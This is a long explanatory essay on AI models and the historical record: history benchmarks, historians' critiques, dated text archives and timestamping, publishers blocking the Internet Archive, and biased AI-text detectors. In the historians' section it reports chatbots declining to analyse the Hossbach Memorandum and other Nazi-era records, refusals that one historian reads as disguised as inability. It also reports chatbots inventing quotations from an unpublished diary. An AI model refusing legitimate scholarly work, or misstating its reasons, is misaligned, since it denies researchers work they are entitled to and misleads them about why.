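But the comparison does not isolate the effect of machine-written text. Newer models may be larger, many of them reason before they answer, and their developers select training data differently. The result would look the same if machine-written text had lowered GPT-5.6's score by ten points and reasoning had raised it by fifty-six. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the improvement in new writing is a side effect of reasoning. A model that can reject a bad draft may write better historical prose without knowing more history.

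The knowledge score is closer to a test of memory, but 140 of its 234 questions test inference or whether the model declines when it should. GPT-6 Astra's 31-point lead over GPT-4o could therefore come partly from better arithmetic and better judgement about missing information. Many of the factual answers come from period reference books. One is the title Philip V held before he became king of Spain, which many other texts also contain. A model could lose all information about the 1874 mill strike and still answer every one of these questions correctly.

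The choice of period also matters. Chronologic takes its authentic answers from texts dated 1930 or earlier, before language models existed. Many of these texts are scanned books, which machine-written web pages do not displace. Damage would more likely appear first in knowledge of recent events, because much of the writing about them is on the web and people are still adding to it. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with recent machine-written pages and one without, and give both the same history questions.

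### History outside English print

Recent models also do well on some history tests in other languages. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) tests them on the history paper of the Matura, the Polish school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 per cent, while human candidates averaged 44.1. These two models did about equally well on world and Polish history, but the other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6 on world history and 91.7 on Polish. The models differed most on the twentieth century and the communist period, which Chronologic cannot test.

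School exams mostly cover what textbooks repeat, and models have scored much lower on harder tests. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* describes a set of questions in 29 ancient and modern languages. GPT-4o answered 18.6 per cent of them correctly with web search and 28.5 per cent with tools for reading scans, translating and searching archives, so some of its failures came from being unable to access or read the material. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results do not show how current models would do.

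*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five history tests and finds that scores fall sharply when models cannot have seen the questions, when the subjects are global rather than Western, and when models must write an answer instead of choosing one. Comparing scores from different tests is therefore a poor way to judge whether models have improved. Measuring improvement requires giving old and new models the same questions.

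Hauser's employer, the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, reported that he looked forward to trying HiST-LLM on newer models such as OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In June 2026, *Reasoning4Sciences* still listed the lack of systematic tests of reasoning models on historical and archaeological tasks as a gap. Chronologic has since filled part of that gap, but only for English. Rerunning HiST-LLM on newer models would be the most direct way to learn whether models still do worst on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa.

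Models' knowledge of history also varies by language. In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), older models generally did better in Western languages than in others, and none dated wars equally accurately across all countries and languages. The tests also have gaps. *HistoryBankQA* (2025) takes its events mainly from Wikipedia, with more in English than in any other language, and acknowledges that this may leave out Indigenous cultures and marginalised regions. If models stopped learning about those communities, such a test might not detect it.

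### Old mistakes in human writing

A model can misrepresent the past without learning from any machine-written text. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) examined how AI systems portray Neanderthals, whom scientists have repeatedly reassessed since the nineteenth century. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Is Rewriting History*, they ran four prompts a hundred times each, using GPT-3.5 for text and DALL-E 3 for pictures. The pictures showed hunched, ape-like figures, matching ideas more than a century old, and left out women and children. The text missed much of the complexity that modern research describes.

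The project began in 2023, and Magnani says a repeat might give different results if newer systems have better access to recent research. GPT-3.5 learned from text written before ChatGPT existed, so its outdated picture must have come from people, and a corpus that ends in 2022 would still contain such errors.

Pseudohistory is a related danger, because people filled books and newspapers with it long before AI could generate it. In the University of Melbourne's *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge* (2026), Michelle Richards, Michael-Shawn Fletcher and Anthony Romano describe an AI-generated picture near the top of Google's image results for "cultural heritage Australia". It shows giant carved stone heads, like those of Easter Island, in a red desert, but no such heads exist in Australia. Stories of the lost continents of Mu and Lemuria are older, and the researchers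 fear that AI will spread such ideas further.

The picture shows that a generated falsehood can reach people who are looking for real heritage, but measuring how often chatbots endorse pseudohistory would require testing several models on many claims. The researchers also object to AI systems reusing Indigenous knowledge without consent, so for some communities, adding more of their culture to training data would be a harm in itself, even if it made the models more accurate.

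González Cantera and Bonacchi questioned GPT-4o in Spanish and English about three memorial sites linked to dictatorships in Spain, Argentina and Chile. Its interpretations of this recent political history favoured dominant and government-aligned views, often with far-right rhetoric, particularly in Spanish. Three sites and one model are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but a factual test with one right answer per question would have missed this kind of distortion.

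### Historians' objections

Some historians doubt that better scores make these systems trustworthy. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT when in 1938 the antisemitic German children's book *Der Giftpilz* was published. The month matters because persecution grew much worse during that year. ChatGPT named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. It also cited an entry about the book in Joseph Goebbels' diary, and Waddington confirmed that the entry was real. In a later session, ChatGPT wrote that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it recommended a neo-Nazi edition as a scholarly resource.

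The useful lead and the errors sounded equally confident, and Waddington could tell them apart only because she already knew the subject. A student might have come away with the wrong author and without the diary entry. An average score is little help here, because a user can't tell whether a particular answer is among the 4 per cent that are wrong.

Waddington also argues that training data is an archive, shaped by decisions about what to record, what to digitise and which institutions to believe. Models reproduce the gaps in this archive, and their prose gives no hint of what is missing. In June 2025 she asked four leading models about effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream scholarship documents extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. The models supplied the material when she pointed out the omission, so they had already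 learned it.

This failure differs from the loss of facts in closed-loop training, but it could lead to the same result if later models learn from the incomplete answers. Chronologic cannot detect it because each question specifies whose perspective the answer should take. Waddington's evidence is also limited because it comes from sessions that one expert chose to document, on subjects that include some of the hardest for chatbots, and it gives no error rate.

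In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) tested what happens when a document is missing from the training data. Sand teaches Japanese history and uses a diary entry that a 16-year-old schoolgirl, Setsuko S., wrote in August 1944 about the Battle of Saipan. She was in the Japanese countryside and knew of the battle only from newspapers. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online.

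Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written in her diary about Saipan. In the real entry, she hoped to be no weaker than the Japanese women who had died there. Gemini Pro wrongly said she was a typist on the island and described her growing disillusionment, using a line from a soldier's diary that many websites quote. ChatGPT invented quotations. Only DeepSeek answered that it had no reliable record of the diary.

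Sand calls this the lowest common denominator problem. Most English writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so the chatbots put Setsuko in the battle and gave her the feelings that popular accounts lead readers to expect. If the report of the 1874 mill strike were missing, a model might describe a strike with typical grievances and a typical defeat. That would be worse than answering "I don't know", because someone could publish the account and a later model could learn from it.

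Sand suspects that invention is fundamental to how generative AI works. DeepSeek's answer is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, though Sand rightly hesitates to generalise from one question. Models can also do better when the prompt allows them to decline. The Chronologic prompt includes an instruction to reply "insufficient information" if nobody in the specified context could have known the answer. Sand's question, like most users' questions, included no such instruction.

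Underwood and colleagues draw on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer to partly answer worries about contamination. Gadamer held that people understand the past by bringing their own viewpoint to it and learning from the differences, not by rebuilding it free of later influence. He called this a fusion of horizons. On this view, hindsight is not always a defect, and a historical model must accept some later influence to talk with people today. Underwood and colleagues think the first convincing historical chatbots may be models that reflect on how the past differed from the present, rather than models built without any later knowledge.

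The free-generation results give this some support, since models with extensive modern knowledge wrote better period answers than talkie did. The reply is a good answer to the claim that only an uncontaminated model could represent 1874. It is a much weaker answer to Waddington and Sand, who object to omissions and inventions rather than hindsight. A historian with modern assumptions can still correct mistakes by reading the diary, which the chatbots did not have.

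One remedy is to give the model the document. Willison (2025) notes that the historian Benjamin Breen, whose early tests were favourable, had supplied the original sources instead of relying on the models' memory. But Waddington found that this can fail too. One system replied that it was unable to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of Hitler's war plans that prosecutors used at Nuremberg. Another time, a system identified the title and date of the minutes of a 1939 conference between Hitler and his commanders, then stopped. Waddington interprets these responses as refusals presented as inability. If she is right, the obstacle is a rule the developer imposed, which a better training corpus would not remove.

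## Keeping dated collections of human text

A chatbot can read the newspaper report of the 1874 mill strike only if somebody has kept a copy, and the copy is more useful if its keeper can show that it is older than ChatGPT. A dated corpus is a collection whose keepers can show that its documents existed by a given date. Several large ones exist, although most began before anyone worried about machine-written text.

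### The comparison with steel

People who want to save text from before 2022 often compare it to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 the air carried traces of radioactive fallout. This made new steel very slightly radioactive and unsuitable for instruments that detect faint radiation, so their builders used older steel, often from scrapped or sunken warships.

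A plate from a ship that sank in 1919 can't have picked up fallout while it was being made. Dates are useful for text in the same way, because a developer who knows that a page existed in 2015 doesn't need to run a detector on it.

In other ways the comparison is misleading. A piece of steel can go into only one instrument, but any number of people can copy a text, so old text is scarce only where nobody kept it or where its owner won't let others copy it. Texts also aren't interchangeable the way old steel plates are, so a million pages of old advertising can't replace the strike report.

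Fallout contamination of new steel has largely stopped being a problem, too. Most nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in the atmosphere after a treaty in 1963, and the extra radiation from fallout fell from a peak of 0.11 millisieverts a year to 0.005 by 2008. Swan makes the comparison with steel in *Epochs of contamination* but acknowledges that modern steelmaking produces clean metal. The machine-written share of the web, however, has grown, and machine-written pages don't decay at a known rate as fallout does.

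### A list of old sources

John Graham-Cumming, a British software engineer and former executive of the internet company Cloudflare, runs the website lowbackgroundsteel.ai. The site points to collections that other people keep, and readers can suggest more. According to *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we’re hoarding pre-AI content* (Edwards, 2025), he set it up in March 2023 as a "clearinghouse for online resources" but didn't announce it until June 2025.

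The best collection on the list for general knowledge is a complete copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. The Arctic Code Vault is a snapshot of open-source software that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, took in February 2020 and stored in a former Arctic coal mine. Its date is equally clear, but it contains little about human history.

The list also includes Project Gutenberg, which offers out-of-copyright books, and wordfreq, the word-frequency data that Robyn Speer froze at 2021. Project Gutenberg's volunteers still add and correct files, so a copy downloaded today is not a snapshot from before 2022, even though the books are old. The same caution applies to the Library of Congress' photographs.

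### The large holdings

| Collection | What it holds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl before 2022 | Repeated snapshots of the web from 2008 | Anyone can download it, but site owners keep their copyright |
| Wayback Machine | Over a trillion saved web pages, from 1996 | Anyone can read single pages; the Internet Archive restricts bulk downloading |
| Institutional Books | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens | At its launch, anyone who accepted a non-commercial licence |
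| Publishers' archives | Back issues of newspapers and magazines | Subscribers, and companies that buy a licence |

Common Crawl's old snapshots are the easiest to train on, since developers already use the archive and its files have fixed dates. However, each snapshot is only a sample of the web, limited to what the crawler could reach.

The Wayback Machine is a service of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. A historian can use it to see what a local history society's website looked like in 2009. It is much less convenient for a developer, because the Internet Archive limits automated access and keeps much of the crawl data private.

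Harvard's collection began in 2006, when Google started scanning the university library's books. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025, *Institutional Books 1.0*) retrieved the scans, checked each volume's copyright status and released the text of those with no known copyright. The result is slightly smaller than talkie's corpus. It covers more than 250 languages, but English, German, French, Italian and Spanish account for about 81 per cent of the volumes.

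Even in this collection, nearly a third of the volumes had no date that the team could use, though about 60 per cent have catalogue dates between 1820 and 1920. Many periodicals lack a usable date because their catalogue entries date the whole series, which is also how later text got into TypewriterLM. The missing dates matter much less for a cutoff of 2022, since almost all of the collection is historical.

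At the launch in June 2025, users had to accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details. The licence allowed a university to train a research model on the text but did not allow a company to train a model for sale. The team did not release the page images but offered to share them with researchers and libraries on request. It also warned that a book whose American copyright has expired may still be in copyright elsewhere.

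The release includes both the original OCR text and a cleaned version. The cleaning program rejoined broken words and removed page numbers, relying partly on a small classifier that identified a line's type correctly only 71 per cent of the time. Keeping the original is a sensible precaution for any collection, because anyone who suspects that the cleaning removed something important can check.

AI companies have dated collections that outsiders can't inspect. Newspaper and magazine publishers also have dated archives, and some now see them as a source of income. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025) argues that an archive is commercially valuable because it records reporting, language and editorial decisions from a period that nobody can recreate.

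### How to prove a date

A reader who accepts the date on a Wayback Machine page is trusting the Internet Archive's staff and security. Cryptography can remove most of the need for that trust by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can make a new file that matches an existing fingerprint.

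Suppose that a library wants to protect about a million scans, including the one of the strike report. The procedure has four steps:

1. The library computes the fingerprint of every scan.
2. A program joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair. It then pairs up the results, and continues until only one fingerprint remains at the top. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
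3. The library publishes the top fingerprint where nobody can change it later, such as in a printed newspaper or on the public ledger of the cryptocurrency Bitcoin.
4. Years afterwards, a historian with a copy of the scan recomputes its fingerprint, combines it with its neighbours up the tree, and checks that the result matches the published one.

With only four scans, whose fingerprints are h₁ to h₄, the published value would be

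top = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) ),

where H is the hash function. To check the first scan, the historian needs just two other values, h₂ and H(h₃, h₄). Each doubling of the collection adds one more, so a collection of n files needs log₂ n. For 1,048,576 files, which is 2²⁰, that makes 20 further fingerprints. At a typical 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, and the historian never has to see the other million scans.

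The third step is essential because someone who controls both a file and the only record of its fingerprint can change both. Starling Lab (2024) compares this to a trucker who cuts the seal on a load and replaces the serial number, which goes undetected if nobody else has the paperwork.

Todd, in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*, describes how a volunteer project used this method to date about 750 million files at the Internet Archive in May 2017, with one tree and one payment. Checking a file in a tree of that size requires 30 further fingerprints. The volunteers didn't have to download the files, because the Internet Archive already lists a fingerprint for each one.

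Those fingerprints came from SHA-1, an older hash function with a known weakness that lets an attacker create two files with the same fingerprint. But the attacker has to make both files together, so, as Todd points out, the weakness doesn't help anyone forge a match for an existing file.

The project timestamps files to guard against a corrupt or hacked archive. An employee could add a forged document to the collection with an old date, but the forgery would lack the timestamp that other files of that date have. A missing timestamp is good evidence of tampering only if nearly all the genuine files have one. The first attempt missed a whole year of files and parts of two others because some directories had not been copied across. It also missed items with no recorded date of addition.

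Individual web pages are harder to check because the project dated the large files in which crawlers store their results. A researcher needs the whole file to check a single page, and many of those files are private. Fingerprints for a trillion pages would take up only 32 terabytes, or a couple of large hard drives. But computing them would mean reading every page, and Todd expected this to need the Internet Archive's direct involvement.

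### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp from 2017 would prove that the scan of the strike report existed in 2017, which would rule out ChatGPT as its source. It wouldn't prove that a journalist wrote the report in 1874, or that the report is accurate.

An old forgery can have as valid a timestamp as a genuine document. *AI is Coming for the Past, too* (Shapiro and Mattmann, 2024) mentions the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, the supposed minutes of a Jewish conspiracy, first published by a Russian newspaper in 1903. The text was exposed as a plagiarised fake in 1921, but Nazi propagandists kept using it. A scan of the newspaper could have a perfect timestamp, and historians would still need to examine the text and its origins to know that it was false.

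A timestamp also can't prove that a file existed before the timestamp was made. If a library first published a file's fingerprint in December 2026, the fingerprint would prove only that the file existed by then. To show that the file existed before 2022, the library would need a record from that time, such as the 2017 tree, or a convincing account of where the file had been since.

The proof fails after even a harmless change to the file. Compressing an image again or running better OCR on a page produces a new file with no recorded history. The library therefore has to keep the original scan and record how each later version came from it. It can do this by storing the original's fingerprint with the new version, as Edwards (2020) suggests in *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here’s how to protect it*.

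Edwards, a technology journalist writing two years before ChatGPT, worried mainly about fake video. He proposed a "cryptographic ark" of the twentieth century's films, music, books, periodicals, software and websites, all with timestamps from a date in the near future, such as 1 January 2022. People a century later could then verify that a recording was older than the tools that could have faked it.

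He also warned that gaps in archives could help forgers. A forger could fake a video from 2001 and dozens of news articles about it, each in the style of a real journalist. If a historian objected that none of the articles appears in the newspapers' archives, the forger could reply that someone had deleted them. This would sound plausible if many genuine pages were missing too.

So every gap in an archive makes forgeries harder to detect, but gaps also cause problems for honest people. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* quotes Manny Ahmed, the chief executive of OpenOrigins, as claiming that media can never be proved real unless someone can prove that it existed before AI became capable of faking it. That is too strong. If a striker's letter turns up in an attic in 2030, it will have no timestamp, but historians can still examine the paper, the ink, the handwriting and the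 family's account of it. Ahmed's claim is closer to the truth for a file that has only ever existed on a computer.

### Publishers and the Internet Archive

News publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive because they fear AI companies will take their articles from its copies. In late 2025, the *New York Times* imposed what the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* reported in April 2026 that 23 major news sites were blocking the Internet Archive's crawler. The *Guardian* lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages.

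Local news sites are also restricting the Internet Archive. In May 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab found that more than 340 in the United States were limiting its access, according to Techdirt, which called this a steep rise. Techdirt's earlier article *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* gave a count of 241 sites. But the May count covered only local American outlets, so the difference between the counts is a poor measure of growth.

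A block on the crawler stops the Internet Archive from saving new articles. It shouldn't by itself erase those saved before 2022, so the loss is mainly to the record of the present. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local journalism, relies on archived articles from outlets that have closed, according to *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Someone doing the same work in 2050 may find nothing from 2026. The weekly paper of 1874 couldn't stop readers and libraries from keeping the copies they had bought. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) makes the same comparison with libraries.

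The publishers' fear has some basis. The *Times* told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies unauthorised access to its articles, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive calls such concerns unfounded, citing one of the Nieman Lab reporters, who found that no publisher could point to direct evidence of scraping through the Wayback Machine. But a lack of direct evidence does not make the concerns unfounded, and The Next Web notes that a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets.

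Bots certainly scrape the publishers' own sites heavily. Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace* reports that one *Financial Times* account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 internet addresses. A publisher that spends money fighting this has an obvious reason to block any other route to its articles.

In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham replied to the publishers that the Wayback Machine is for human readers and that his staff limit and monitor automated use. The service faced waves of automated traffic in September 2026, and the Internet Archive apologised in *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) for protections that sometimes locked out real people.

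Two developments in late 2026 could ease the conflict. On 30 October, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised a single setting that lets a website refuse AI training, according to The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*. Microsoft plans to honour it from February 2027 and Google sometime that year. Publishers in the United States and Britain are also asking for laws requiring crawlers to identify themselves. If both measures worked, a newspaper could let in an archive's crawler and still refuse to supply AI companies.

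But the setting applies only to future training by companies that adopt it, and it doesn't stop their bots from visiting a page for other purposes. The historical record depends on articles being both archived and included in training data, but an article whose publisher opts out may survive in an archive and still never enter a training corpus.

### Other ways to lose a collection

Most lost web pages disappear for reasons unrelated to disputes over AI. A 2024 Pew Research Center study found that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. About a quarter of the pages it sampled from the whole decade were gone. The Internet Archive calculates that the Wayback Machine has saved roughly 15 per cent of that missing quarter, or about four of every 100 pages sampled.

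An owner can also remove old articles deliberately. In October 2026 many articles disappeared from Jezebel, a feminist news site founded in 2007. *Who Owns a Newsroom's Memory?* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises reports that put the number at more than 100, while the editor of a sister site thought that at least 1,000 had gone from the two sites together. Some returned without their pictures and, in many cases, without the writers' names. The owner, Paste, disputes important parts of this account. Timestamped copies would at least show what the articles had contained.

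Physical and digital libraries also lack the money and staff to take in everything worth saving. A photography curator at the Library of Congress told Starling Lab that at least one photojournalist offers the library an archive every week, but that it can acquire only one every five years (about one in 260).

The Internet Archive does much of this work alone. In 2023 a judge ruled that it had broken copyright law by lending ebooks, and a cyberattack the following year took the Wayback Machine offline for weeks. The archive gained some official standing in 2025, when the US Senate made it a depository for government documents. In late 2026, more than 80 of its 124 eligible American workers signed up to join a union, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing*. One organiser argued that fair pay and job security were necessary to sustain the archive in the long term.

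Copying text leaves the original intact, so a collection can be protected by keeping copies in several institutions and countries. A single lawsuit, attack or funding crisis would then be much less dangerous. Besides storage, each institution needs permission to hold the material and people to look after it.

### Who should have access

Shapiro and Mattmann want AI companies to do much of this work. The companies have already collected a large share of the world's digital text to train their models, so they could record time-stamped copies of historical documents now and make later forgeries easy to expose. The copies would not have to be public, because a library could check a document by comparing its fingerprint with the stored ones. This would avoid many of the copyright problems that obstructed Google's plan to put millions of books online.

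This would work well for exact copies. A forger who changed one name in a newspaper story would produce a file with no match. But a new scan of the genuine newspaper or the letter from the attic would have no match either. Someone would have to compare the texts as well as the fingerprints, which would require access to the stored copy.

The proposal would also make AI companies the keepers of evidence about the past while they sell systems that generate text about it. Publishing the fingerprints would reduce the danger by preventing a company from secretly replacing a document, but the company could still refuse to show the document to anyone.

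More ambitious policies would guarantee access to the text itself. Many countries require publishers to give copies of their books to national libraries, a rule called legal deposit. Governments could extend this rule to cover web archives and allow some machine learning. They could instead require companies with large collections from before 2022 to share them on fair terms. Either policy would raise problems of privacy, copyright and market power.

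Old web pages contain a lot of personal information, including posts that people wrote as teenagers and later deleted. Sharing a snapshot from 2015 would make those posts available again. If a library deletes a file but keeps its fingerprint, the proofs of date for all the other files still work. But the library can't recall copies it has already given out, so privacy is a strong reason to let people use web archives on the library's own computers instead of distributing copies.

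Copyright is hardest to resolve for the most useful material. Collections like Harvard's already make many older books available, so a guarantee would add most for text from 1931 to 2022. Authors and publishers often still own the rights to that text and could reasonably ask for payment. A model can also reproduce passages from its training text, so keeping the documents inside a library wouldn't fully protect them if a model trained on them were used elsewhere.

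Both sides can appeal to fair competition. Back catalogues of news and books have become a "hot commodity" for AI training, according to The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026). Techdirt reports that Reddit blocked the Internet Archive because it wanted to sell its users' conversations through licensing deals. This market favours companies that can afford to pay. The largest ones also copied much of the web before sites restricted access, so new restrictions do the most harm to universities, small firms and groups working in languages with little text.

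Free access for everyone would not necessarily help the smaller groups most, because the companies with the most computing power could use it most. It would also take income from publishers, some of which still pay reporters. Different terms for different material therefore seem more workable than one rule. Fingerprints could be public, anyone could download out-of-copyright text, and researchers could work with the rest under a library's supervision. Commercial developers would pay for copyrighted text, at rates a new company could afford.

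### What a frozen collection cannot contain

A collection that ends in 2022 contains no account of later events. That may not matter much in 2026, but by 2050 the collection will be missing 28 years of history.

Like the corpora of the historical models, a frozen collection leaves out later discoveries about earlier events. Suppose that in 2024 a historian compared the strike report with the mill's wage books and found that the newspaper had repeated the owners' false figures. A model trained on the frozen collection would learn the false figures but not the correction.

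It makes more sense to select documents by when people wrote them than by when the files were made, and to accept a library's catalogue and page images as evidence of the date. A rule that excluded every file made after 2022 would also exclude new transcripts of old documents, such as those of the Boston newspapers. Selecting by date of writing lets the collection keep growing, although each new transcript needs checking for words that the software supplied.

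For events since 2022, archivists can keep taking dated snapshots of the web, with human and machine-written text mixed together. A snapshot from 2026 preserves text that existed that year, and researchers can return to it if they find better ways to tell the two kinds apart. This won't be possible for pages that nobody saved, so the blocks on archive crawlers may do more lasting harm to the record of the 2020s than to anything written earlier.

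## Finding human text written after 2022

A snapshot of the web from 2026 mixes human and machine-written pages, and no collection that ends in 2022 can replace the human part. Suppose that warehouse workers in Massachusetts went on strike in 2025, and that the only first-hand account is a post one of them put on a personal website. Developers and historians have three ways to tell that post from a chatbot's generic article about the strike:

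| Method | Who has to cooperate | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Nobody | The wording resembles machine output |
| A mark placed in machine output | The company that runs the model | A particular system produced much of the text |
| A signed record of origin | The author or publisher | A particular person or organisation issued this exact text |

Most text people have put online since 2022 has neither a mark nor a signature, so detection is the only one of the three methods that can be used on it.

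### A million pages through a detector

Suppose a developer has a million pages and 24 per cent are machine-written, roughly the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web. Suppose also that the developer uses a detector that catches 90 per cent of the machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human-written ones, then deletes every flagged page.

| | Machine-written | Human |
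|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 240,000 | 760,000 |
| Deleted | 216,000 | 7,600 |
| Kept | 24,000 | 752,400 |

The machine-written share falls from 24 to about 3 per cent. In the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, where the error floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, this would lower the floor about sixtyfold. For a general-purpose model, that improvement is worth the loss of 7,600 human pages. The loss matters more for the historical record, because if the warehouse worker's post is among those pages, the 752,400 that remain can't replace it.

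The 1 per cent is also an average. Suppose that 38,000 of the human pages (5 per cent) come from people whose style leads the detector to wrongly flag 10 per cent of their pages. They lose 3,800 pages, half of all the human pages lost, while everyone else loses about 0.5 per cent of theirs. The overall rate is still 1 per cent, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the difference.

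### Whose writing detectors wrongly flag

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is, and plain sentences with a small vocabulary are predictable whoever wrote them. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3 per cent of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector (Schnell 2026, *Who Wrote This?*). The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

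Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false-positive rate fell to 11.6 per cent. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors flagged more of the American essays as machine-written after ChatGPT simplified them. This is good evidence that limited vocabulary caused many of the false alarms.

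Newer commercial detectors do much better on some kinds of writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays "AI" if applicants submitted them before ChatGPT's release. But GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results. A developer who wants to remove partly machine-written pages would therefore lose more human-written ones.

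Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, examined 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a version that a professional editor had corrected. These are results for five of their 13 detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022:

| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
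| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The editors changed the style but kept the content, so the detectors were responding partly to style, though they differed in which style they classed as human. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show that non-native speakers fare worse. A detector that flags every manuscript also has an unsuitable cut-off, which a user could change. Binoculars had a near-perfect result, but this is less impressive because it also misses most text from recent models. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

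Errors can be much larger outside English. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1 per cent of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 28.5 per cent of bilingual web pages from before 2022. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, probably because the detector was reacting to page templates. A filter might therefore remove most of a bilingual community group's site, including several accounts of the same event.

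One public detector wrongly flagged 81.4 per cent of human passages in Kazakh as machine-written, according to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026). It also tended to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text. Detectors recalibrated on human-written Kazakh wrongly flagged only 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of human passages, but they missed much of the machine-written text.

The evidence on genres and other groups of writers is thinner. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which literature reviews were especially prone to false alarms, presumably because they are formulaic. Minutes and official notices are also formulaic and may be at similar risk. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that OpenAI's 2019 detector, the only one they tested, flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from Reddit forums for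 autistic people and 1.5 per cent from general forums. They could not confirm which writers were autistic.

### Whether filtering helps the next model

Drayson and colleagues tested filtering on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, and repeated the process for nine more generations. In the main experiment, each generation's pool was half human text and half machine-written text, with no labels.

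They didn't delete suspicious samples. Their detector gave each sample i a score qᵢ between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be machine-written, and the chance of drawing that sample for training was

wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)^b / Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ)^b,

where b controls how strongly the score counts. With b = 2, a sample that scores 0.1 is 81 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.9. The detector classified 95 per cent of texts correctly when they resembled its training data. This fell to 86 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of human text and on text by GPT-4, which was not among the models it had trained on.

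When GPT-2 generated text at a temperature of 1, the weighting had lowered its perplexity by 26 per cent by the last generation, compared with training on the whole pool. In three other combinations of model and writing method, the reduction was only 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. When the pool held one human sample for every two machine-written ones, the reductions ranged from 3 to 7 per cent.

When the pool held equal amounts of human and synthetic text, the weighted models did better than models trained on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But their method drew 1.5 times as many samples as the pool contained, or three times the number of human samples, and the extra training may explain part of the gain. They also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia, not whether the models retained rare facts.

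Weighting is less drastic than deletion because a wrongly flagged post stays in the pool and may still be sampled. But if the post scores 0.9, it will rarely be sampled.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, screen whole batches of text before training, so that mistakes on single documents tend to cancel out. They measure a batch's variety of vocabulary, its share of rare word sequences, and how much three small models disagree about its predictability. The batch's score is its distance from older, human-written text:

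s = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ),

where f holds the three measurements, μ their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together.

The test of whether filtering helps was tiny. The researchers mixed eight invented facts into 37 batches, 70 per cent of them machine-made, and removed the highest-scoring batches before fine-tuning a small model. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts even with nothing removed, so there was no damage for filtering to repair. Removing 75 per cent of the batches also deleted some of the facts, and recall fell to five or six. The experiment shows the risk of removing too much but can't show whether filtering helps.

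Screening may also take a lot of computing time. The full method took 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens on one processor core without optimisation, and FineWeb has 15,000 billion tokens. Myakala and colleagues could cut this time by about 62 per cent by running the three models only on borderline batches, and graphics processors would presumably reduce it much further.

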